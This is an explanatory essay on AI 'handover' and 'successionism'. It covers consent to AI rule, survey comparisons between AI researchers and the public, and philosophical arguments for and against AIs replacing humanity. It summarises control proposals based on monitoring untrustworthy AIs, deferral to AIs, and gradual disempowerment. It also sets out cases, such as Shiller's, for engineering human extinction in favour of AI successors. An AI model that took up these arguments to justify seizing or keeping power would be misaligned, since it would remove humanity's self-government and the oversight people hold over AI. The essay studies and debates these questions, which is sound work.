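AI 2040 shows why consent is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Its treaty is between the United States and China, which together have roughly a fifth of the world's people. In Alexander's account, the other countries become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that accept the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. If the handover worked the same way, most people would live under an AI that their governments had little power to refuse. The plan's AI forecasters are meant to help voters and politicians see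 where each policy leads, but informing voters in one country doesn't let them consent for people in another.

A handover that people could undo would be easier to justify. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a follow-up to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, suggests that AIs might later return decisions to humans, so people should keep their own institutions running in the meantime. This would help only if the AIs were willing to give power back, because a parliament that survives at an AI's discretion offers some continuity but can't force the AI to return power.

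Amodei answers the consent objection by insisting on legitimate democratic processes. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) replies that nobody voted for the race to build machines that can replace human workers, and that people wouldn't vote for it given the chance. This criticism applies to every leading AI company, including those whose heads oppose handing control to AI.

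### Opposing handover without a better plan

Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he thinks opponents underestimate how hard it is to avoid. He argues that once superintelligence exists, every alternative he knows of either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He concludes that the only plan that avoids both handover and anything at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

He tests this on a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control. Barak would use monitoring and trustworthy AIs to keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. For this to work, safety methods have to keep pace with AI's abilities, so someone must limit how fast those abilities grow. Barak says people will quickly lose control on the current path, but according to Mowshowitz, he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce the limit.

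Competition is one reason a compromise might not last. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that organisations tend to succeed by giving more of themselves over to AI, whatever their original aims. The same competitive pressure drives gradual disempowerment, and it could operate even if everyone involved opposed a handover.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also makes a practical case for deferring to AI. It argues that people cannot control sufficiently capable systems, so one of the main remaining strategies is to let trustworthy AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions. The safest time to do this would be when AIs are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Someone can recommend this as the least dangerous option and still wish it were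 unnecessary.

This kind of resignation seems common, though nobody has measured how common. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, but her figure includes both those who welcome it and those who see no way out. She has also said that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

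Whether the world can avoid building superintelligence depends largely on whether countries could keep an agreement not to build it. AI 2040 considers a complete pause, which it calls Plan S, and expects that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade. It acknowledges that people who think the agreement would last have more reason to prefer the pause. Two people who equally dislike AI rule could therefore still disagree about whether to plan for it, if only one of them trusts the US and China to keep a treaty.

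## How far apart are the public and technologists?

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers or company staff whether they would accept AI replacing humanity, so nobody can measure the gap between them and the public. People in AI circles report that few technologists welcome replacement, but that many more would go along with a handover. In the most direct comparison of the two groups, AI experts were more comfortable than the public with AI judging court cases, but they rated AI destroying humanity as worse than the public did.

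### Estimates from conversation

Teslo seems to be the only person who has offered a percentage for technologists. She estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community holds some version of handoverism. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay, and much of it draws on what people there told her or what she overheard. Conversations like these can show which views exist but not how common they are, because the people someone meets are not a random sample of the community. Even in a random sample of 30 people, if a third favoured handover, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 350 people.

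Williams repeated the estimate as the share of the AI safety community that "supports" handover, but the estimate also includes people who are only resigned to handover. He added that Teslo thinks the view is even more common inside AI companies.

The Axios report about Anthropic also changed in the retelling. Axios said some employees think humanity should hand over authority "in many cases". Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* changed this to "in certain circumstances". Castro wrote only that some people there believe AI could eventually take on such decisions. Readers might get very different ideas of how strongly these employees favour handover, depending on which of the three they saw.

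Mowshowitz thinks most AI leaders know that handover is unwanted. He and Teslo may be describing some of the same people, since an employee who dislikes handover but has no better plan would fit both accounts.

The impressions agree more about replacement. Jaron Lanier, going by what he has heard at dinners and conferences, thinks few people believe in it. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place, but she writes that successionism "doesn't seem like a popular or common position". Both are critics who could make their warnings more dramatic by saying the view was widespread, so their calling it a minority view is some evidence that it is one. However, people may hide such opinions from critics.

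Sigal Samuel's account of the Worthy Successor symposium is the weakest basis for estimating how many technologists want AI to succeed humanity. Some guests disagreed with the premise, and even a full list of supporters would give only a minimum. Suppose that 50 employees of AI companies had attended, that all 50 wanted a successor, and that their companies employed 10,000 people. At least 0.5% of the staff would then hold the view, but the true share could be 1% or 30%, because nobody would know what the other 9,950 thought.

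### Why the largest survey of AI researchers can't answer the question

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The group asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes, and 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad.

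Readers of the survey's results can't tell which researchers would welcome AIs replacing humanity. The survey gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Two researchers might each see a 30% chance of replacement, but one dreads it and the other would be delighted. The first would put 30% under "extremely bad". The second would give the same answer if she followed the survey's example. If she followed her own values and put the 30% under "extremely good", she would look like someone who expects humans to flourish.

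Respondents also answered three further questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A single answer therefore covers replacement, an empty planet and the harsher kinds of handover. Handoverists would also have to decide whether a comfortable life under AI rule counts as severe disempowerment. Like the main question, these three were about how likely an outcome was, not whether the respondent would accept it.

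The answers also depended on the wording. The median was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing such an outcome, and 10% when it was about humans being unable to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so the second scenario can't be more likely than the first. Different researchers answered each version, so the inconsistency could arise without anyone noticing it.

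In the survey, 55% of 671 researchers said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 38% of researchers in the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Some of them may think the public is right to worry but worries about the wrong things.

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. This is normal for such a large survey of experts, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in the journal version, published in October 2025, that most groups had responded at similar rates. That version still covers only the surveys from 2022 and 2023, and more recent research has other subjects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided on how risky self-improving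 AI is and when it might arrive.

### Opinions about the pace of AI

Researchers and the public have both said how fast they want AI to develop, but they were asked different questions. AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of AI researchers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of US adults.

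| Survey | Respondents | Too fast, or should slow down | About right | Too slow, or should speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Sandle, November 2026 | AI researchers | More than half, including those who would stop | – | – |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | US adults | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Researchers surveyed in 2023 and the public surveyed in 2026 differ by 29 points on slowing down AI. The newer survey of researchers suggests that much of this gap comes from the three years between the two surveys, and that researchers may now be within about 14 points of the public. But it may have reached a different kind of researcher, so it doesn't prove that opinion in the field has shifted.

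In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI's abilities could grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

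Far more technologists have therefore publicly expressed a fear of losing control than a wish to give it up. But a petition includes only the people who agree with it, and a handoverist or someone hoping for a worthy successor could sincerely sign this one.

### Asking both groups the same questions

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public, the same people whose ratings appear in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. Each person rated 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71. When rating how positive or negative a development would be, they had to assume it came true, so this question was about their values and they could answer it without believing the forecast.

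The table shows average ratings of likelihood and value for the statements most relevant to replacement, handover and merger. The scale runs from −100 to +100, and negative numbers mean unlikely or undesirable.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Value: experts | Value: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |
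| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | −23 | −37 |
| makes political decisions | +4 | −17 | −29 | −50 |
| administers justice in legal matters | −6 | −29 | −12 | −43 |
| becomes part of the human body | +6 | −14 | +13 | −21 |

The forecasts differ most on whether AI will destroy humanity within a decade. Experts thought this very unlikely, while the public thought it only somewhat unlikely. But experts also considered this outcome far worse than the public did. The paper's text describes the public as more negative about it, but the averages show the opposite.

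Experts were less negative than the public about AI administering justice. They were mildly in favour of AI becoming part of the human body, which the public disliked. The two groups gave almost the same ratings to losing control of AI.

Each person saw 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each one. If the experts' answers varied as much as those in the whole survey, a difference of up to about 25 points between experts and the public could easily be due to chance. The differences in value on destroying humanity, considering humans a threat, justice and the human body are all larger than that, but the 21-point difference on political decisions is smaller.

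The averages also limit how many experts could have liked the idea of AI destroying humanity. People chose from six options, the mildest positive one scoring +20. Since the experts averaged −81, at most 16% of them, or about four people, could have chosen a positive answer. That maximum assumes that those people all chose +20 and everyone else chose −100. The same calculation gives a limit of 47% for the public, which is too high to indicate how many actually liked the idea.

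These answers don't show that experts are more attached to humanity than the public is. Experts used more of the scale than the public did on all sorts of statements, good and bad, and some members of the public may have answered without much thought. The word "destroys" also suggests violence, and the statement doesn't mention successors, so an expert could be horrified by it and still accept a peaceful replacement by conscious AIs.

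On AI in positions of authority, the public and experts may disagree less about values than about how well AI would do the job. Experts thought an AI that administers justice would be fairly useful (+22), whereas the public thought it would be fairly useless (−26). Both groups saw a high risk in AI making political decisions (55 and 63), but experts saw more benefit (−5, compared with −31 for the public). People who became convinced that an AI judge was fairer than a human one might therefore move closer to the experts, unless they objected to being judged by a machine at all.

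Experts also gave less weight to risk. With perceived benefit held constant, each extra 10 points of perceived risk went with a fall of about 2 points in experts' overall rating of AI, compared with 3.6 points for the public. Experts may have different values and be more willing to take risks for a benefit, or they may expect someone to deal with the risks. Still, the two groups ranked the 71 statements in much the same order from best to worst (a correlation of 0.86).

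Interview research suggests some agreement about human control. Brauner and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups widely supported human oversight of AI, particularly in high-stakes areas such as healthcare.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults about AI that can have experiences. The median researcher gave a 70% chance that such AI would exist by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 60%. The gap between these forecasts is small. People within each group disagreed about whether anyone should create such AI and what rights or protections it should have. The forecasts matter to anyone who would accept only a conscious successor. Researchers may be slightly more likely than the public to think one is possible,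 but that doesn't mean they are more willing to be replaced by it.

### How large is the gap in acceptance?

The available figures on handover are consistent with either a large gap or no gap. Williams says handover is popular in the AI communities of San Francisco and Berkeley but extremely unpopular among the general public. However, in the Blue Rose poll that Teslo reports, 41% of Americans did not reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Some of them were probably unsure, just as some of Teslo's 30% to 40% of the safety community are merely resigned. If the unsure and the resigned both count as accepting, the public looks at least as accepting as the safety community.

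A stricter standard would count only people who *want* AI to rule. At a rough guess, about 23% of the public would meet it, but nobody knows how many of Teslo's 30% to 40% would. The share inside AI companies could be much higher than either figure, as Teslo suspects, but no one has measured it.

There is no figure for the share of the public or of technologists who would accept replacement. The German study gives no sign that AI experts are more relaxed than the public about AI destroying humanity. The small group devoted to reducing existential risk, whose interests overlap with those of the AI safety community, were also much more likely than the public to find extinction uniquely bad. If technologists do accept replacement more readily, it is probably because they expect a better successor, and no study has asked both groups about such a successor.

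Some of the measured differences may come from age and sex rather than from working on AI. In the German study, 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was 36.5, compared with 51. The comparison did not adjust for either. Experts' value ratings were about 16 points higher than the public's, averaged across the statements. Sex alone could explain this gap only if men rated AI about 50 points higher than women of the same age, which seems implausible. Age alone could explain it only if ratings fell by about one point with each extra year. Smaller effects of both could together account for a good part of the gap.

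Education is harder to separate from expertise, because almost everyone who publishes AI research has spent years at university. Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily make people less worried about it. In the Bryson Gillette survey, Americans who knew a lot about current AI were far more likely than those who knew little to call extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. If experts are less worried than the public, something other than knowledge may be responsible. For example, people who find AI frightening may be less likely to make a career of it.

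Nationality could also affect the comparison. Most of the experts in the German study worked in Germany, but AI Impacts surveyed researchers worldwide, and most of the polls on AI rule are American. In IE University's 2021 survey, people in China were much more supportive than Americans of giving parliamentary seats to an AI. Comparing an international group of researchers with the American public could therefore show a large gap even if researchers in each country held the same views as the public there.

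## Why do people accept or reject an AI successor?

Supporters of an AI successor argue that AIs would be humanity's children, that they could live better lives than people do, that preferring humans is a prejudice, or that nobody can stop them anyway. Opponents appeal to loyalty, doubt that machines feel anything, object to the loss of self-government, and argue that nobody has the right to decide for everyone. Each side also has psychological explanations for the other's view. Most of these reasons come from philosophers, bloggers and people in AI. Pollsters have seldom asked about them, so it is hard to say how many people find each one convincing.

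### Reasons for accepting a successor

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | When children outlive and outdo their parents, the family continues | AIs that people made and taught would be humanity's children | Replacement would continue humanity, not end it |
| Greater value | Future lives should go as well as possible, if the cost to people now is fairly small | AIs could live much better lives than humans | Humans should make way for AIs |
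| Prejudice | It is wrong to care less about someone because of a trait that doesn't matter morally | Having a brain of cells and not chips is such a trait | Preferring a human future to an AI one is prejudice |
| Inevitability | Superintelligence will come and take over whatever anyone does | There is no point in resisting what is bound to happen | People should accept AI successors |

The argument that AIs would be humanity's descendants goes back to Moravec's "mind children", and Sutton has made a similar comparison. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes Sutton as saying that people guide and teach their children, "but ultimately, they grow into their own beings". But a child's success gives other families no reason to die out. Kulveit, an AI researcher who also worked on the paper about gradual disempowerment, objects that most people want their own children to inherit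 the future.

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) sets out the argument from greater value in detail. Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing and cruelty.

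Shiller starts from the principle, which many people accept, that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit now, for instance by worsening climate change. Such policies also change which group of people is born, so they usually don't make any particular future person worse off. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to choose the group with worse lives, there must be a similar reason to choose the group with better lives. On this argument, we would have reason to choose AIs if they would have the best lives of all and need less land and energy.

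He concludes that people should "engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide, and imagines that each generation could be smaller than the last, with AIs keeping the final humans company. He doesn't think anyone should stop people from having children.

Shiller answers three objections to replacing humanity with AI. The first is that flaws give human life its depth, and he replies that designers could give AIs whichever flaws make a life better. The second is that medicine might perfect humans instead, but he expects that starting from scratch would be easier, and human bodies would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He thinks AIs could be more varied, and that a token number of people could live on in small communities, though this would turn replacement into a very unequal kind of coexistence.

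His argument is more vulnerable on how much people alive today would lose. The principle applies only if they would lose comparatively little, and Shiller mainly considers whether the last humans would be lonely or in despair. But many people seem to care about humanity lasting a long time, and knowing that it will soon end could make much of what they do feel pointless. If a supporter answered that even this loss is small compared with millions of years of happy lives, then almost any sacrifice by people alive today would also count as small, and the principle would be far more demanding than it first appeared. Shiller accepts that sceptics may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

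Some supporters put more weight on intelligence than on happiness. Kulveit quotes Faggella on a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents". But people don't normally think that a genius's pain matters more than anyone else's. Shapiro adds that even if machines were superior, it wouldn't follow that they should take over the cosmos, and that humans try to preserve many other forms of life.

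The charge of prejudice can begin with ordinary beliefs. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) combines two of them. The first is that any being at least as capable as humans of conscious practical deliberation deserves at least equal rights. The second is that AIs will soon be that capable. If there were many such AIs and their interests conflicted with ours, theirs might have to take priority.

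Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar argument about insects. If moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pain and pleasure, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would together matter as much as 10¹³ people, more than 1,000 times the world's population. They leave open whether readers should accept such conclusions or find them absurd enough to reject a premise.

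Someone can accept equal rights for AIs without accepting replacement. People who oppose racism want races to have equal rights, not for one race to replace another. Equality therefore seems to favour coexistence. This argument is weaker if AIs can copy themselves by the billion, because giving each copy equal weight would leave humans with a tiny share of the total.

Kulveit cites an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil as an example of the argument from inevitability. They wrote that the only real choice is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. They don't mention the end of humanity in that sentence. If a successor is inevitable, that may be a reason to tolerate it, but not to want it. Death is inevitable too, and hardly anyone concludes that it is good or should come sooner.

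Shapiro also doubts the first premise. He expects machines to surpass humans in almost every meaningful ability, but he thinks investors have no reason to fund humanity's replacement. He considers whether replacement could happen by accident, through a series of small compromises, but isn't convinced.

### Reasons for rejecting one

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
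| Loyalty | People may put those they have special ties with first | All humans share such a tie | People may keep the world for humans, even if AIs would live better |
| Doubt about feelings | A world where nobody feels anything has little or no value | Nobody can be sure that AIs would feel anything | Replacement is too great a risk |
| Self-government | People have a right to a say in how their society is run | AIs that took over would deprive them of it | A takeover would be wrong even if AIs governed better |
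| No right to decide | An irreversible decision for everyone needs everyone's consent, or at least a legitimate authority | No company, government or generation has either | Nobody may bring about replacement |

Shiller argues against loyalty to humanity on the grounds that attachment to one's own kind also leads to biases about race and sex. But partiality is not always prejudice, since a mother may feed her own child first as long as she doesn't steal another child's food to do it.

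It is harder for defenders of loyalty to say whom they are loyal to, because a peaceful replacement needn't harm anyone alive, and the humans who miss out would never be born. One possible answer is that people can be loyal to something that outlasts individual people, such as a language, a town or, in Scheffler's argument, the chain of human generations.

Someone who doesn't favour humans could still reject an AI successor because they doubt it would have feelings. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a 2024 commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal for a fallback successor, considers AIs that preserve human psychology but have no experiences. It asks how many people would want to live extra years like sleepwalkers, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel. It also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, that make ever greater advances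 in science and culture with no one there to experience them. The commentary accepts that knowledge or achievement might be good for a being that feels nothing, but doubts they would be worth much.

Shiller calls relying on doubt about whether machines can feel a "precarious position" for anyone who strongly opposes replacement, because science might one day show that they can, and the moral question would remain. This doubt is therefore a better reason to delay replacement than to reject it permanently.

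How long to wait depends partly on how people think about risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the successors would feel nothing, which would make their world worthless. Someone who multiplies value by probability would still accept them if a conscious AI civilisation would be more than twice as good as a human one. Others would refuse to take a 50% chance of losing everything of value.

The argument from self-government applies most clearly to a handover, or to the time before the last humans die, since a world without people has nobody to disenfranchise. Supporters can reply that voters who freely chose replacement would be governing themselves, much as a country does when it votes to join a union that limits its powers, although a country can usually leave a union later.

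Kulveit argues that people alive today have no right to make extinction-level decisions for all possible future humans, and that doing so would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. He thinks the main ways to bring about replacement are force and trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. Shapiro similarly asks what authority anyone has to declare humanity inferior or unworthy.

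The best reply to opponents of AI succession is that keeping the world for humans also decides for everyone, including the AIs that would then never exist. If possible humans count, it is hard to see why possible AIs shouldn't. Opponents can avoid this problem by appealing only to people alive now, who haven't agreed to be replaced. They can also point out that humanity can choose a successor later, but can't reverse the choice once humans are gone. Kulveit accepts that a future humanity may want some kind of handover, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively. Someone could hold this view and still believe that a world of AIs would be better than ours.

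### Successors in podcast debates

To find out which reasons people actually give, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, known for its long interviews about AI. The episodes ran from 2018 to April 2025 and featured 408 speakers. The analysis had four main steps:

1. One model split each transcript into passages on a single topic.
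2. Two models independently summarised the passages and broke each argument into a chain of premises and a conclusion, and a third compared and combined their work.
3. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgement, and noted whether the speaker had stated it or left it unsaid.
4. They sorted the conclusions into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral, then paired opposing chains to find the earliest point of disagreement.

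All three models agreed at least 75% of the time on every task they shared. The catalogue of arguments about existential risk contains 216 chains, and these are the ones most relevant to succession:

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI carries life and humanity's legacy beyond Earth, even if biological humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
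| A future of people, machines or hybrids is not inherently threatening | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |
| The loss of every conscious mind would destroy all value | Pessimistic | 3 | 2 |
| Machines will outlast biological humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
| Extinction by AI is less bad than a biological catastrophe, because the universe could still do something interesting | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |

The successor-species argument made up about 3% of the chains. It is a forecast that people will stop contributing anything unique, become a bottleneck, and end up marginalised or obsolete. Truong and colleagues list it as pessimistic, so the six speakers who made it can't be counted as welcoming a successor. Only one speaker directly argued that one kind of human extinction would be less bad because AI would survive it (the last argument in the table).

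Podcast guests are not a random sample. Most of those who discussed AI risk were academics or technology executives, and about 88% were men. The recordings also end more than a year before the 2026 dispute over handover.

Truong and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how AI will behave and much less about values. In 7,477 pairs of opposing chains of premises about existential risk, value judgements were the root of the disagreement roughly five percentage points less often than their share of all premises would predict.

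This finding may not extend to succession, because speakers left more than 90% of their value judgements unsaid and the models filled them in. For example, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warned about superintelligence, the models added the premise "Humanity being destroyed is bad" and gave it a confidence of 100%. That is a safe assumption about Yampolskiy, but a successionist may reject it. If the models added this premise for everyone who didn't mention it, the analysis could have missed some of the disagreement about values.

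### Relief from the distress of building AI

Kulveit suggests why successionist ideas might spread whether or not they are true. Most people who build advanced AI want to think of themselves as good, but they also know the arguments that AI could end in disaster. Teslo notes that Anthropic's head of alignment, for example, has put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Kulveit thinks this conflict causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that don't fit together.

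Kulveit describes four other sources of distress: sadness about becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and the clash between AI's dangers and the familiar idea that progress is good. Successionism could relieve all of these, because AI developers who believe it can see themselves as heroes, with history on their side and a good future ahead. Nobody needs to have designed it for this purpose, because people combine older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty or the fight against racism, and repeat the combinations that appeal to them. He adds that chatbots may spread milder versions when they talk about partnership with humans or "cosmic evolution".

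He thinks fewer people relieve the distress through successionism than by believing that the risk is low or that it is better for the good guys to build AI first. Some people don't seem to need a comforting story. Teslo describes an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic and expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," Lin said.

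It would be easy to make the theory fit all of these reactions, so testing it requires a prediction that could turn out wrong. Kulveit predicts that the pressure will be stronger among people who are socially closer to AI development and will grow as human-level AI approaches. If so, AI developers should accept successors more often than similar people in other jobs. But people who already like the idea may be more likely to go into AI, so researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they joined the industry.

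Researchers could also compare developers who think AI is very dangerous with those who think it is safe. If Kulveit is right, the first group has more distress to relieve and should be more attracted to successionism. If people instead accept successors because they find the arguments convincing, their acceptance should depend more on whether they believe machines can be conscious and happy. An experiment could remind a random half of a group of developers of the harm their work might do, then ask all of them about successors. Greater acceptance in the reminded half would support Kulveit, whereas a greater wish to slow AI development would suggest that distress leads to caution instead.

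The early supporters don't fit Kulveit's theory especially well. Moravec welcomed his "mind children" in the 1980s, when he thought robots were still decades away from overtaking people. However, Kulveit is trying to explain why the idea spreads, not who thought of it first.

Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show that successionism is wrong. A patient may believe in a drug because the alternative is frightening, and the drug may work anyway. Kulveit, who considers successionism false and dangerous, recognises this and gives his arguments against it separately. But if his theory is right, developers would come to welcome successors whether or not it was wise. Their opinions would therefore be less useful as evidence, though their arguments would still need an answer.

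One commenter objected that Kulveit could have written a very similar post about AI safety. People who warn of an AI catastrophe also get to see themselves as heroes. The commenter added that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread.

### Unfamiliarity, films and wounded pride

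If the public rejects AI successors because AI is unfamiliar, people who know it better should object less. Eriksson and colleagues linked experience of AI to greater acceptance, but in the Bryson Gillette survey, knowledge of AI was linked to greater concern about extinction. Neither study covered AI successors. A general fear of technology also seems unlikely to fully explain the rejection, since CBS News reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances in AI even though they worry about jobs.

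Science fiction is another popular explanation. Two of the podcast speakers argued that a century of stories about robot takeovers has led people to expect one. Truong and colleagues didn't test this opinion. Researchers could test it by showing a film about hostile robots to some participants, chosen at random, and then asking all participants about a peaceful successor. Stories about killer robots don't easily explain why most people in the Blue Rose poll rejected a future in which AI goes well. Films like *WALL-E*, in which machines look after idle and comfortable humans, might explain it better.

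A third podcast speaker attributed talk of extinction to status anxiety among prominent men in science, who are used to being the smartest person around and feel threatened by a smarter machine. That may be true of a few scientists, but it can hardly explain majorities in national polls. Even someone whose fear of AI comes entirely from films or wounded pride could be right that nobody has the right to decide humanity's future for everyone else.

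### What the Blue Rose answers say about motives

Teslo thinks the Americans in the Blue Rose poll were reacting to the prospect of gradual disempowerment. In her view, futures that sound wonderful in a story look different when people imagine living in them. She writes that most people "sense, instinctively" that these futures would erode their power, even if they have no name for the process.

This would explain why majorities rejected both a world without work (65%) and a world run by superintelligent AI (59%). But people could have given the same answers for other reasons. Some may want the sense of purpose a job provides, or worry about paying the rent. Others may distrust whoever would manage the change. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI's impact on jobs. Others may fear what people would do with such powerful AI. In the Quinnipiac University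 poll, this worried more Americans than AI acting by itself. And some respondents may not have believed that the AI would behave well.

The results Teslo reports don't distinguish between these motives, because they show what people want but not why. They also don't show how many people rejected both futures, which could be anywhere from 24% (65 + 59 − 100) to 59% of respondents. A large overlap would fit Teslo's reading, but also a general dislike of AI.

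Asking people for their reasons would help, although they might struggle to describe an instinct or make up a reason afterwards. An experiment would be more informative. All participants could read about the same world without work, but a random half would also learn that citizens keep a binding vote over what AI does and own equal shares in the robots. If far fewer people in that half rejected that world, loss of power would probably be an important motive. If the guarantee made little difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who fear gradual disempowerment may not believe it would last.
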